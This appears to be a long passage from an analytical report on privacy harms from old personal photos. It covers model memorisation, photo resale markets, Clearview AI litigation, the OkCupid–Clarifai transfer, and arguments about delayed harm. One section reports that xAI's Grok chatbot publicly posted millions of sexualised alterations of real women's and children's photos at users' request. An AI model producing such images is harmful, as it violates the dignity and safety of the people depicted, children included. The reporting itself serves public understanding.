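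*Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises research that links memorisation to the size of the training set, the number of duplicates and the capacity of the model. It also cites work showing that partial memorisation of an image is harder to detect than full memorisation. Tests that look for whole copies may therefore miss a face reproduced in a new scene. Lemley and Cooper point out that failing to extract a training example does not prove that the model hasn't memorised it.

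Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicate images before training, according to *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research on image generators. The people most at risk are those whose pictures many websites have copied, including private individuals whose photo once went viral or accompanied a widely shared news story.

### Making fake pictures of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, an AI chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, to alter photos of real women and children so that they appeared in bikinis, undressed or in sexual poses. Grok's account posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that it posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine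 days.

Estimates of how many were sexual depend on the method. Conger and colleagues, who work for *The New York Times*, used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million, or 41 per cent of the total, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated a total of about three million, or 65 per cent. Its count also included men and children, and it treated anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Computer Weekly reported a study by the research group AI Forensics, which found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of cases from the last week of December.

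The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, chance could shift that total by about a fifth in either direction. None of these estimates separates altered photos of real people from pictures of invented ones, so they do not show how many people Grok's users victimised. According to Conger and colleagues, some victims were actresses or influencers and others appeared to be ordinary users. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" under a sexualised image of herself.

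X restricted image requests to paying users on 8 January. On 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it restricted the feature further, saying it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's X account for images of real people in revealing clothing. That restriction did not cover Grok's separate app. The British regulator Ofcom's page *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in October. The European Commission is investigating too. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) notes that none of X's three annual risk reports under that law had assessed Grok as a potential risk. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people in photos took effect in early December 2026.

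Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has found similar misuse of photos in schools. In a July 2026 advisory, eSafety said it had received more than 100 reports between January and March about anonymous accounts targeting schools and their staff. In almost all of these reports, the images came from schools' own websites or social media accounts. The material included AI-generated dance videos, face swaps, memes made from staff portraits and invented stories about teachers and principals.

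The advisory describes sexual fakes of pupils as a related problem. Reports from under-18s about digitally altered intimate images doubled in 2025, though greater awareness may explain part of the rise. eSafety's *School photo posts vulnerable to emerging AI threat* mentions a "significant number" of recent cases of AI-made child sexual exploitation material in schools but gives no figure. The advisory also cites overseas reports that criminals took pupils' photos from school websites, made sexual fakes and tried to extort money from a school.

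The advisory asks schools whether archived pages and past posts still need to be public, which is its most useful question for people in old photos. A staff portrait from years ago can be used for a face swap if the teacher is still recognisable. The advisory also warns that the regulator may be unable to order the removal of a fake that is humiliating but not sexual, especially when the target is an adult.

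### Whether training or possession does the harm

Two hypothetical cases help to separate the harms. In the first, no developer ever trained a model on a given photo. In the second, a developer trained a model on the photo, but no copy of it, or of any faceprint computed from it, still exists.

| Harm | No model ever trained on the photo | A model trained on it, but no copy survives |
|---|---|---|
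| Identification | Possible from any copy or stored faceprint | Not possible from this photo |
| Inference | Possible from any copy | Not possible from this photo |
| Reproduction | Not possible | Possible but rare, chiefly for photos with many duplicates |
| Fabrication | Possible from any copy | Possible chiefly for people with many photos in the training data |

Training on many people's photos still makes the tools possible, even though no one photo matters much to them.

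This distinction is relevant to a claim by Human Rights Watch. In 2024, the organisation found photos of Australian children, including some posted by schools, in the dataset LAION-5B. Its *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026) connects those findings with the eSafety advisory and says that such practices "enable the creation of convincing deepfakes", including sexualised images of children.

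There is little evidence that particular children appeared in fakes because their photos were in a training set. Human Rights Watch does not cite such a case. The eSafety reports trace the images to pages that anyone could visit. In an earlier enforcement case, eSafety warned a company whose two websites let users upload photos of real people. Australian pupils had used the sites to make sexual fakes of their classmates. In those cases the user supplied the child's face, so the fakes could be made whether or not a developer had trained on that child's photos.

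Human Rights Watch also conflates two kinds of content that the regulator describes separately. The group says much of the content in the 100 reports depicted both children and staff and included sexualised deepfakes. The advisory's examples from those reports are mainly non-sexual mockery of staff, and it discusses sexual fakes of children elsewhere.

The claim is more plausible for children's photos as a group. A proper test would compare two models that differed only in whether their training data included children, but Human Rights Watch does not cite such a test. It might find that leaving children out makes fakes of them less convincing, but it would have to cover both tools that create a picture from text and tools that alter a supplied photo. The latter need less information from training about what a particular child looks like, because the photo already shows it.

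Training on abuse images would be more serious. Vergnolle mentions accusations, in connection with a lawsuit, that Grok's developer trained its model on child sexual abuse material. The accusations are unproven. If they are true, the training may have directly helped the model produce more such material, and it would have wronged the children in the original images again. Even then, Grok's users would have chosen their victims by choosing which photos to alter.

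Scraped datasets can also contribute to fakes by making copies of photos easier to find. Hong and colleagues describe a search tool that LAION's team offered alongside LAION-5B so that people could look for their own pictures and request removal. But anyone could use it to look for pictures of someone else. The website is no longer available, but the code is. A caption with a child's full name and preschool, like the one from Perth, would make such a search easier. A dataset can help someone obtain a photo in this way even if no developer has trained a model on it.

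Human Rights Watch wants Australia's planned Children's Online Privacy Code to ban scraping children's photos for AI training and digitally manipulating children's likenesses. The ban on manipulation would cover fakes whatever the source of the photo. The ban on scraping would reduce the number of copies held by strangers and prevent models from memorising the pictures, but it would not stop a pupil from saving a photo from the school's website to make a fake.

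## How personal images are sold on

Anyone can scrape old photos of strangers, but it may be easier to pay someone who already has them. Resale means selling images, or access to them, to a party the poster never dealt with. A seller can hand over the files, license a developer to train on them, or keep them and charge customers for searches.

### Licences to train on old archives

AI developers got most of their early training pictures for free. They then began to pay as well, according to Reuters' *Inside Big Tech’s underground race to buy AI training data* (2024), which drew on interviews with more than 30 people who knew the trade. Copyright holders were suing them, publishers were blocking their crawlers, and some of the material they wanted was behind logins and paywalls. When developers pay for an archive, its owner supplies the files, so no scraping takes place.

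In the months after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple made deals to train on material from Shutterstock, a stock image agency. Shutterstock's finance chief told Reuters that these deals were initially worth $25 million to $50 million each and that most had since grown. Freepik, a competitor, licensed most of its 200 million images to two large technology companies for 2 to 4 cents each.

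Those libraries consist mainly of pictures that people made to sell. Photobucket, which hosted photos for users of Myspace and other early social networks, holds 13 billion photos and videos, many of them personal. In 2024 it was discussing rates of 5 cents to $1 per photo with several developers. Even at 5 cents an item, one licence for the whole archive would bring in $650 million, and Photobucket could then license the same files again. By then its number of users had fallen from 70 million to two million.

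Defined.ai, a Seattle company that supplies training data to large developers, quoted $1 to $2 per image, $2 to $4 per short video and $5 to $7 for an image containing nudity. It says it obtains consent from the people whose data it uses, removes identifying details and shares its earnings with those who provide the material. Its chief executive, Daniela Braga, avoids the archives of platforms such as Photobucket because a model might produce a likeness of someone who never agreed.

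These figures date from 2024 and come from sellers, who benefit if buyers expect high prices. Many large market research firms told Reuters that they had not begun to measure the trade, in which companies often keep their agreements secret. One firm that had tried, Business Research Insights, estimated its size at about $2.5 billion.

### Scraped data and dating profiles

Buyers who don't need a licence can buy images from a scraping firm. *The Great Scrape* reports that most AI companies either scrape data themselves or buy data that others have scraped, and that some firms now hire out their bots. These sellers have no agreement with the people in the pictures, and often none with the websites.

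In the best-documented bulk sale of personal photos, the artist Joana Moll and the Berlin organisation Tactical Tech bought one million dating profiles from USDate, an American dealer, for €136 in May 2017. *The Dating Brokers* (Moll, 2018) reports that the profiles included almost five million photos, along with usernames, email addresses, ages, professions, physical descriptions and sexual orientations. Vice's *Shady data brokers are selling online dating profiles by the millions* put the price at about $153, which works out to roughly 300 photos per US cent, and pointed out that the trade happens openly.

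| Material | Seller | Price per image | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating photos with profiles | USDate | About 0.003 cents | 2017 |
| Stock pictures | Freepik | 2 to 4 cents | 2024 |
| Users' uploads | Photobucket (in talks) | 5 cents to $1 | 2024 |
| Images sold with consent | Defined.ai | $1 to $2 | 2024 |
| Images containing nudity | Defined.ai | $5 to $7 | 2024 |

The sales differ too much in date and in what was sold for a strict comparison, but the intimacy of the dating photos was clearly not enough to make them expensive. A developer who pays a dollar for a picture is partly paying for the seller's assurance that it had the right to sell it. USDate offered no evidence that it had this right and would not say where its profiles came from.

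Moll found that dating companies buy profiles for commercial reasons. A new site needs members to attract others, and an established one wants to show its subscribers new faces. A person who filled in a profile for one site may therefore appear on another they have never heard of.

To trace the bundle, Moll and Tactical Tech first searched the web for copies of the photos, but the results did not tie them to any one site. They then examined invisible tags inside the image files, which linked the photos to the dating site Plenty of Fish. This does not show how USDate got the profiles. The site might have shared them with a partner, or someone might have scraped them.

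Moll also mapped more than 700 linked companies and services that could have used the profiles. This is weaker evidence because the map does not show that those companies ever held the photos. It also appears to include corporate affiliates and firms that place tracking cookies, which record what people do on a website.

### When a company is sold or fails

A company can also obtain an archive by buying the company that owns it. Match Group bought Plenty of Fish for $575 million in 2015, and by 2018 Match Group ran more than 130 dating sites and apps. Moll read the terms of several and concluded that they allowed any of the brands to share user data with the others. Plenty of Fish's own policy mentioned sharing information with its parent and sister companies, but it did not specifically say that a profile might appear on another dating service. The profile of someone who had joined a small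 Canadian site in 2008 thus passed to a large American company without any action by the user.

Photos can also change hands when a company goes bankrupt. Its assets are sold to repay creditors, and a shrinking photo site's main asset may be its photos. The new owner may have different plans for them, and the company that made promises to users may no longer exist.

### Why old photos gain value

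The value of a photo archive depends on what buyers can do with it. In 2009, Ana's beach album was worth little to the photo-sharing site beyond the ads it could show beside her pictures. The same photos became more valuable when better face recognition made a clear face beside a name useful to people who wanted to identify strangers, and when image generators created demand for billions of captioned pictures. Because storage is cheap, a site can keep every photo until new techniques create a use for it.

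A face search index becomes more useful with each photo its operator adds, since a new photo with a name attached can identify the same person in all the older ones. Clearview AI had scraped more than three billion images when *The New York Times* exposed it in 2020. By 2025 it had more than 60 billion, according to the National Law Review.

Each sale also makes it harder for Ana to find out who has her pictures, and she cannot send a request to a company she can't identify. Photobucket declined to name its prospective buyers, citing commercial confidentiality, and the large technology companies would not discuss particular deals with Reuters. USDate concealed the source of its files, so even a buyer needed a forensic investigation to guess where they came from.

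A person whose photos are resold loses the benefit of any conditions she agreed with the site where she posted them. The seller keeps its own copy, so two parties now hold the photos, and a limit on reuse binds only the companies that signed the contract. Such limits tend to be lost as data is passed on, as happened to the ban on commercial use in MS-Celeb-1M's licence.

### Paid face search

Face search companies keep the image files and sell searches of them. Clearview AI sells to government agencies, while PimEyes sells to the public, so a stranger, an employer or a former partner can search for someone's face.

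Some lookup services offer a similar result by other means. ClarityCheck, a US-registered company, advertises that customers can find the name and social profiles of anyone in a photo, but says it doesn't use facial recognition. An ordinary image search looks for the same or a similar picture, while facial recognition compares faceprints. Arntz (2026) reports in *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service* that the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found more than nine million of the company's image files, about 450 gigabytes, in online storage that anyone could open without a password.

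ClarityCheck disputed that the files were public, arguing that a visitor needed a web address that search engines did not list. Fowler had found the addresses in the code of the company's own site. ClarityCheck restricted access only after Wired magazine contacted it in July 2026, a month before the news came out, although Fowler had alerted the company earlier. Nobody knows how long the storage had been open.

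ClarityCheck asks customers to confirm that they own the photo they upload, appear in it or have permission to use it. As Arntz points out, a checkbox can't stop anyone from lying. Someone curious about Ben could therefore give a new copy of his face to a company he has never dealt with, which would create a risk even if the search found nothing.

### How Clearview AI built its index and who buys access

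Clearview AI's crawlers scan the open web, including social media, news sites and the payment app Venmo, for pictures of faces. In the US federal appeals court decision *In re Clearview AI*, Judge Hamilton (2026) explains that a search links to the sites where the photos appeared and can therefore reveal someone's name, relationships, politics and religion.

Clearview's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in security camera footage. Macy's, the department store chain, is a defendant in the American litigation. The plaintiffs also allege that Clearview gave access to political allies, including members of Congress.

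In May 2022 Clearview settled a separate suit by the American Civil Liberties Union. The settlement permanently bars it from giving private parties access to the database unless it complies with Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires written consent before a company collects a person's faceprint. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out. Since at least then, its customers have been federal and state agencies and their contractors, according to Hamilton. Cushing and Masnick, who write for the technology site Techdirt, say US immigration enforcement spends heavily on the service.

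The ACLU settlement changed who could buy access but left the photos of people outside Illinois in the index. It helps people who don't want a department store to identify them, but does very little for those who fear being identified by the police or immigration authorities.

### Fines and orders in Europe

Data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK have fined Clearview roughly €100 million in total, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint from Austrian NGO over EU data collection*. France fined the company €20 million in 2022 and imposed a further penalty in May 2023 because it had not paid, Fortune (2024) reported. The Dutch authority imposed the largest fine, €30.5 million. The Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) dates that decision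 to 16 May 2024 and adds that the authority issued four orders that in effect require Clearview to stop operating in the EU.

The Dutch authority announced the fine that September and threatened up to €5.1 million more if Clearview disobeyed. Clearview had not objected to the decision and so lost its right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. The fine is therefore final, though that does not guarantee Clearview will pay it.

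Clearview argues that European law doesn't apply to it. Ton-That said in 2022 that the company had no clients or premises in France, and it told the Dutch authority that it served only intelligence and investigation agencies outside the EU. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb says Clearview has ignored the EU decisions and not paid the fines, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

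In October 2025 noyb asked Austrian prosecutors to bring criminal charges against Clearview and its managers. Regulators have trouble collecting money from a company with no European office, but criminal law can reach individuals. noyb argues that the executives could go to prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. The complaint does not oblige prosecutors to charge anyone. In *60 miliard tváří*, the Czech journalist Vlačihová judged the Clearview case to be a test of Europe's enforcement tools that was going badly.

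### The British dispute over jurisdiction

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice over its scraping of UK residents' images. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against such decisions, ruled that the regulator had no jurisdiction over Clearview.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025, accepting three of the regulator's four grounds of appeal (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*). According to the ICO's summary, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the judges found that Clearview's processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that work for foreign police forces and governments does not exempt it. They sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether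 the fine and the notice were justified. In December, however, the Upper Tribunal allowed Clearview to appeal before the lower tribunal reconsiders the case.

The Court of Appeal heard that appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the issues from the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator. The judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK. If it does, it loses. If it does not, they must decide whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers. If the processing is unrelated, Clearview wins. If it is related, Clearview can still win by showing that services to foreign governments fall outside British data protection law.

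Clearview denies that its technology monitors behaviour and says an order to delete the data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). The denial is partly reasonable, because the company may take no interest in a particular person until a customer uploads their picture. But it can find matches only because it has already collected photos of that person over many years, and a customer who sees them together may learn where the person has been and with whom. The warning about its business is also plausible, because a faceprint does not show which country someone lives in, and Clearview might struggle to delete UK residents' data without dismantling much of the index.

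No judgment had been reported by early December 2026. Even if the regulator wins, the lower tribunal must still rule on the fine itself, and the regulator would then have the same trouble collecting it as the other European authorities.

### The American settlement

After the newspaper exposed Clearview in January 2020, people in its database began to sue. A judicial panel sent eleven of the cases to one federal court in Illinois, where the plaintiffs sought to represent everyone in the US whose biometric data was or had been in the database. The Illinois law allows damages of $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Clearview could not have paid anything near that to millions of people, and the mediator, a retired judge, said it could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars.

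The lawyers therefore negotiated a share of Clearview. Members of the class would have received the value of a 23 per cent stake if the company went public, merged or was sold. The stake was worth about $51.75 million, based on the company's estimated value of about $225 million in January 2024, which was drawn from its confidential accounts. A court-appointed official could instead have sold the stake to an investor or, until 30 September 2027, demanded 17 per cent of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business.

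Illinois residents were to get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. If every US resident were in the index and filed a claim, someone in Illinois would get about 70 cents, someone in California 35 cents and someone in Ohio 7 cents, before lawyers' fees. Fewer claims would mean larger payments, but people with only one share would still get little at any realistic number of claims.

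All eight original class representatives refused to agree to the settlement with Clearview, and the lead lawyers replaced them. The district court approved the deal in March 2025 over the opposition of a group of state attorneys general. Two class members then appealed. Public Citizen, the consumer group that argued their case, says the deal would have made class members endorse the activity they were complaining about, because they would have gained more if Clearview had sold more searches.

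On 13 July 2026 the appeals court set the approval aside, but for a narrower reason. Every representative who had agreed to the settlement came from one of the four favoured states, so nobody had bargained solely for the people with one share. Hamilton rejected the other objections, reasoning that a stake in the defendant can be a fair settlement and that this one could be fair without limiting Clearview's conduct, partly because people outside Illinois had weak claims.

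The case is now back in the district court. The class members do not own any part of Clearview, and the parties may negotiate a similar deal with separate representatives for those in other states.

### Platforms against scraping firms

Large platforms have tried to stop scraping through the courts. Meta and X have each sued Bright Data, which sells scraped data and the tools for collecting it. But platforms also benefit from scraping. *The Great Scrape* notes that Meta had hired Bright Data to scrape for it before suing the company, and that Microsoft forbids scraping of its own sites although its affiliate OpenAI has scraped much of the web.

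Solove and Hartzog find that decades of litigation over scraping have been indecisive, with scrapers winning some cases and websites winning others on the same legal grounds. Most claims concern property and contract. The people whose data is scraped are rarely represented, and courts have given little attention to their privacy.

Suits of this kind do not settle whether Ben can object to a scraper's copy of the beach photo, whether the scraper must delete it after Ana has deleted hers, or what someone who buys the copy owes him. A victory for the platform would not necessarily help him either, since a platform that can keep scrapers out can more easily charge for the same material. Reddit, for example, struck a deal to license its content to Google, according to Reuters.

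### Who gets paid

Licensing has advantages over scraping. The developer knows where the pictures came from, and courts and regulators have a company they can question. A contract can forbid attempts to identify people, require the buyer to remove someone who objects, or set a date for deletion. Google told Reuters that it would act immediately, up to ending the agreement, if it found that a supplier had broken its code of conduct, which includes privacy rules. Licence fees may also keep an old site running, so its users do not lose their albums.

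Having to pay for images also discourages developers from taking everything. CommonPool's 12.8 billion pictures would cost $256 million even at Freepik's lowest rate of 2 cents per image, so its makers might have considered which ones they needed. But most universities, including teams like the one that audited CommonPool, could not afford such a collection, and the largest companies would have the best data.

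The parties to these deals keep the terms secret, so outsiders cannot check whether a contract contains any privacy conditions. A company can also hand over photos directly without setting any conditions, and the FTC alleges that OkCupid did so.

The money goes to whoever controls the files. One of Defined.ai's suppliers, a Brazilian entrepreneur, said he pays the owners of photos, podcasts and medical data 20 to 30 per cent of the deal. On a picture that sells for $1 to $2, the owner would get between 20 and 60 cents. He also buys pictures of crime scenes, war injuries and operations, to train systems that block violent images. He gets these mainly from police, freelance photojournalists and medical students, so the victims and patients do not appear to be among the people he pays. He employs nurses to anonymise the pictures.

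The same gap appears in less disturbing material. McIntyre (2024), in *How your data ends up in AI training sets*, follows a video of a man slipping in a Moscow street, which a gig worker in Pakistan had uploaded to YouTube. A developer who wanted to license the clip would naturally approach the uploader or YouTube, and neither would have much reason to look for the man.

American law may also steer companies towards uses that don't benefit the person depicted. The Illinois statute forbids companies to sell or otherwise profit from people's biometric data. Biometric Update's *US courts training plaintiffs and defendants on repurposing biometric data* reports that a federal judge in California threw out a claim under that rule against Google, which had allegedly trained software on IBM's Diversity in Faces collection. Google had argued, citing an earlier ruling for Microsoft, that training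 does not count as profiting. A separate claim that Google had collected the data without written consent survived.

The market works best when the person who posts a photo is also the person in it. Braga said Defined.ai prefers to get social media photos from the influencers who made them, because they have a clearer right to license them. An influencer who sells a selfie knows about the sale, can refuse it and receives the money. Ana could sell her beach photos on the same terms, but she would also be selling images of Ben and his child. A platform that wanted to pay all three would first have to identify them, and the quickest way would be to run their faces through a search engine like Clearview's.

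## What counts as harm when it comes years later

A company that breaks its promises by giving away its users' photos has done something wrong. It is harder to say whether the company has harmed them, because something may happen to the people in the pictures only years later, and often nothing happens at all.

Citron and Solove's *Privacy Harms* (2022) defines harms as injuries, setbacks, losses or impairments to well-being that leave people or society worse off than before. It also cites the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who asked whether someone's interest is in a worse condition than it would have been without the interference. Feinberg's comparison suits old photos better because so much else happens to a person between 2009 and 2026 that comparing before with after reveals little about the effect of one album.

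Citron and Solove sort privacy harms into seven types. The examples below apply their types to old photos.

| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Injury or death | A stalker uses face search to find a woman who has moved away |
| Economic | Lost money, or a higher risk of losing it | A fraudster finds a picture of a passport through an image-text dataset |
| Reputational | Damage to a person's standing | Pupils turn a teacher's staff portrait into a humiliating fake |
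| Psychological | Distress or disturbance | Lapine finds her medical photos in LAION-5B |
| Autonomy | Loss of choice or control, including broken expectations and missing information | A dating site passes on photos without telling its members |
| Discrimination | Disadvantage because of membership of a group | An employer rejects a man whom software has labelled gay |
| Relationship | Damage to trust between people | A patient stops letting doctors take photographs |

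*Privacy Harms*, an Open University teaching page on the same typology, mentions extreme physical harms, such as stalkers murdering people after learning their addresses, and people in some countries facing torture or execution if their sexual orientation becomes known. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025), a study of privacy incidents that people described in their own words, adds the loss of psychological safety, which the typology left out.

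A wrong is a breach of something owed to a person, such as a promise or a legal duty, and it may cause no measurable loss. Citron and Solove give the example of Palatine, an Illinois village that printed drivers' personal details, including height and weight, on parking tickets left under windscreen wipers. They call this a clear violation of a federal privacy law, but in 2015 an appeals court rejected a driver's claim because there was no evidence of an injury such as stalking or identity theft.

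Citron and Solove's typology of harms includes thwarted expectations and lack of control, so they would say that the drivers did suffer harm. Their view makes it easier to sue over broken promises in courts that require harm, but it blurs the useful distinction between wronging people and harming them. If every broken promise is a harm, a court that finds harm learns only that a promise was broken. It seems clearer to say that OkCupid wronged its users when it gave away their photos, and then to ask separately how much worse off that left them.

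### Why harm comes late

*How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*, a 2019 investigation by *The New York Times*, follows one family's pictures over 14 years. Dominique Allman Papa, a mother in Evanston, Illinois, joined Flickr in 2005, uploaded photos of her children Chloe and Jasper, and largely forgot about the account. In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released a collection of 100 million photos and videos for research. Yahoo distributed links so that pictures would drop out if users deleted them or made them private, but some researchers downloaded the images and passed on copies. In 2015, University of Washington researchers used the collection to build MegaFace, a dataset of more than four million photos of some 672,000 people.

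Part of the delay came from technology, because nobody could have warned Allman Papa in 2005 about a use that did not yet exist. Her children's pictures became valuable because face recognition performed poorly on young people, and the Washington team saw family albums as a way to improve it.

The family also found out late. Neither Yahoo nor the university notified anyone. MegaFace contained no names, but each picture had a number linked to the photographer's Flickr account, and the reporters used these numbers to trace people. If the team had removed the numbers, the Papas would probably never have learned that the children were in the database, even though the removal might look like a privacy improvement.

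An old photo can also become dangerous because the person's life changes, even if the technology doesn't. A woman may leave a violent partner, or a gay man may take a job in a country that criminalises homosexuality. The *Times* spoke to a 15-year-old in Las Vegas whose uncle had posted photos of him as a toddler after a family reunion. He was training in cybersecurity, avoided posting pictures of himself, and worried about what the database might mean if he ever worked for the National Security Agency. The *Times* did not report that anything had happened to him as a result of the photos.

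These delays call for different precautions. Prompt notice would have helped the Papas in 2015, but it would do little for someone whose photo becomes dangerous only after they change jobs or partners, unless they could still have the copies deleted then.

### OkCupid and Clarifai, 2014 to 2026

The OkCupid case has the best-documented timeline of any such handover, largely because the FTC spent six years on it. OkCupid supplied the photos directly, so they were not scraped.

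In September 2014 Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, wrote to Maxwell Krohn, one of OkCupid's founders, that the dating site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data". Krohn sent OkCupid users' photos from his personal email account, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *Stein v. Clarifai, Inc* (2021). The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that OkCupid's president and chief technology officer were also directly involved, and that Clarifai paid nothing for nearly three million photos and the users' demographic and location information.

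OkCupid's privacy policy at the time allowed it to share personal information with service providers, business partners, companies in the same group and authorities with a legal demand. It promised to inform users and let them opt out if it shared their information with anyone else. Reading the whole policy in September 2014 would therefore have given a user false confidence.

The FTC had a chance to discover the transfer almost at once. In November 2014, it sent OkCupid questions as part of an unrelated privacy investigation. OkCupid answered that neither it nor its affiliates had shared users' personal information with third parties unless it was anonymised or combined with other users' data, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Federal Trade Commission v. Match Group, Inc.* (2023). The FTC closed that investigation in 2015. Users didn't know about the photo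 transfer or OkCupid's answer.

On 13 July 2019 *The New York Times* reported Zeiler's statement that Clarifai had built a face database with OkCupid pictures. OkCupid's spokeswoman replied that Clarifai had approached the company in 2014 about working together and that the two had made no commercial agreement. Her reply did not rule out OkCupid having given Clarifai the photos for free. According to the FTC, OkCupid went further when users wrote to ask, telling them it was false to imply that it had released their information to Clarifai. Users could now learn of the accusation, but they had two conflicting accounts and no way to check whether their own pictures were involved.

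By the end of July 2019, OkCupid's parent company, Match, had sent Clarifai a letter demanding that it destroy any profile images it had copied and anything derived from them. Users did not see the letter. Clarifai certified the deletion almost seven years later.

The FTC opened an investigation and in March 2020 demanded documents and answers from Match. Match produced some 600 pages within about two months but withheld many internal messages about its response to the newspaper, saying they were legally privileged. In May 2022 the FTC went to court to obtain 136 of them. Match asked to keep most of the case secret until the court had ruled on those documents, and accused the FTC of acting in bad faith. In May 2023 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to seal the record and found that Match had not identified anything privileged in it. The FTC says it eventually enforced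 its demand. From June 2022, users could learn from the court filings that a regulator was investigating.

The FTC filed its complaint and a settlement together on 30 March 2026. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars the companies from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share or delete OkCupid users' information, and requires them to keep records and report to the FTC. It does not require them to pay anything, notify the people in the photos or have the pictures deleted, and it expires after 20 years. The filings gave users their first official account of the transfer, eleven and a half years after it took place.

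The FTC had no authority to issue penalties for the violations it alleged, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*. It also lost a possible route to refunds during the dispute, when the Supreme Court ruled in April 2021 that the FTC could not recover money for consumers under the provision on which it later based this case. It is doubtful that OkCupid's users lost much money as a result, since the company had given the photos away for free.

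Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the data. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted the models trained on the photos and had never shared the photos with third parties. It did not tell Reuters how many models there had been or how long they had been in use. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Deleting the models may or may not repair any harm, but it makes it harder to find out what the photos had contributed.

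In two sentences of its complaint, the FTC asserts that consumers have suffered "substantial injury" and will continue to, but it doesn't describe any. The FTC could be this vague because it accused the companies of deception. Had it accused them of unfairness, the other main ground in the same law, it would have had to show that their conduct caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, and Citron and Solove note that emotional harm usually doesn't qualify. There is no public evidence that anyone stalked, defrauded or publicly identified an OkCupid user because of the transfer. The clearest effects were that OkCupid broke its promise and kept users from making choices such as opting out or closing their accounts.

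### The argument that no one was harmed

A defender of Clarifai, or of a developer that scrapes photos, could argue as follows.

1. One photo hardly changes a model. Without it, the developer would have ended up with practically the same model.
2. Most people never find out that a developer used their photos, so the use causes them no distress and changes nothing in their lives.
3. If someone later identifies, harasses or makes a fake of a person in the photos, that later act is the harm, and the developer did not commit it.
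4. Therefore the developer has harmed no one.

A single photo makes little difference to a large image generator such as Stable Diffusion, which has 160 million training images, except in the rare cases where the model memorises it. In a face search index, however, one picture is enough to identify someone. Individual photos also matter more in small, specialised collections, but it is hard to tell how far this applies to Clarifai, which has not said what share of its training data came from OkCupid.

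A tiny effect per photo can still add up to a large effect. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an imperceptible amount, so that together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The reply is even stronger against an AI developer. Ana's contribution is negligible, but she is not the one accused. The developer uses all 160 million photos itself, so it cannot say, as each torturer could, that it contributed almost nothing.

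This reply shows that the developer is responsible for what the whole collection makes possible, but not that it harmed Ana. The victims of a model are often people who were never in its training data, like the women whose photos Grok's users uploaded. If misuse of a generator caused $16 million of damage, and its 160 million training images shared the blame equally, each image would account for ten cents. Such damage is a reason to regulate the developer or make it pay the victims, but a poor reason to pay Ana for her image's share.

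Citron and Solove argue that many small injuries to the same person, such as an unwanted email or an unauthorised transfer of data, become serious in total when they come from hundreds or thousands of companies. This applies to someone whose old photos sit in several datasets, a face index and a resold dating archive. No single holder may have done much to her, but together they have made it nearly impossible for her to remain unidentified. The argument doesn't settle how to divide the responsibility among them.

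Most people remain unaware, but that doesn't settle whether they have lost anything. Jordan Stein, an Illinois woman who joined OkCupid in 2013 and uploaded about five photos, learned about Clarifai from the newspaper in 2019. If harm consisted only of distress, the transfer would have been harmless for nearly five years, and the newspaper would have caused the harm by reporting it. A company could then protect its users from harm by hiding what it had done. It makes more sense to say that Stein lost the chance to refuse in 2014 and discovered the loss later.

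It is harder to say how much such a loss of control matters. Some of the people the *Times* found in MegaFace were indifferent. Chris Scheufele, a web developer in Springfield, Illinois, said that people who put things online should expect scraping, though he had not asked his wife, who appeared in his photos. Stein still used OkCupid when she sued, which might mean that she cared little or that she saw no point in leaving once the photos were gone. If every copy made without permission counted as a serious harm, saving a friend's holiday picture would count too. The argument that losing control is a harm is strongest where someone had promised control, as OkCupid had. It also applies to people who never had control, such as Ben and his child, but their complaint is that they had no choice, not that anyone broke a promise to them.

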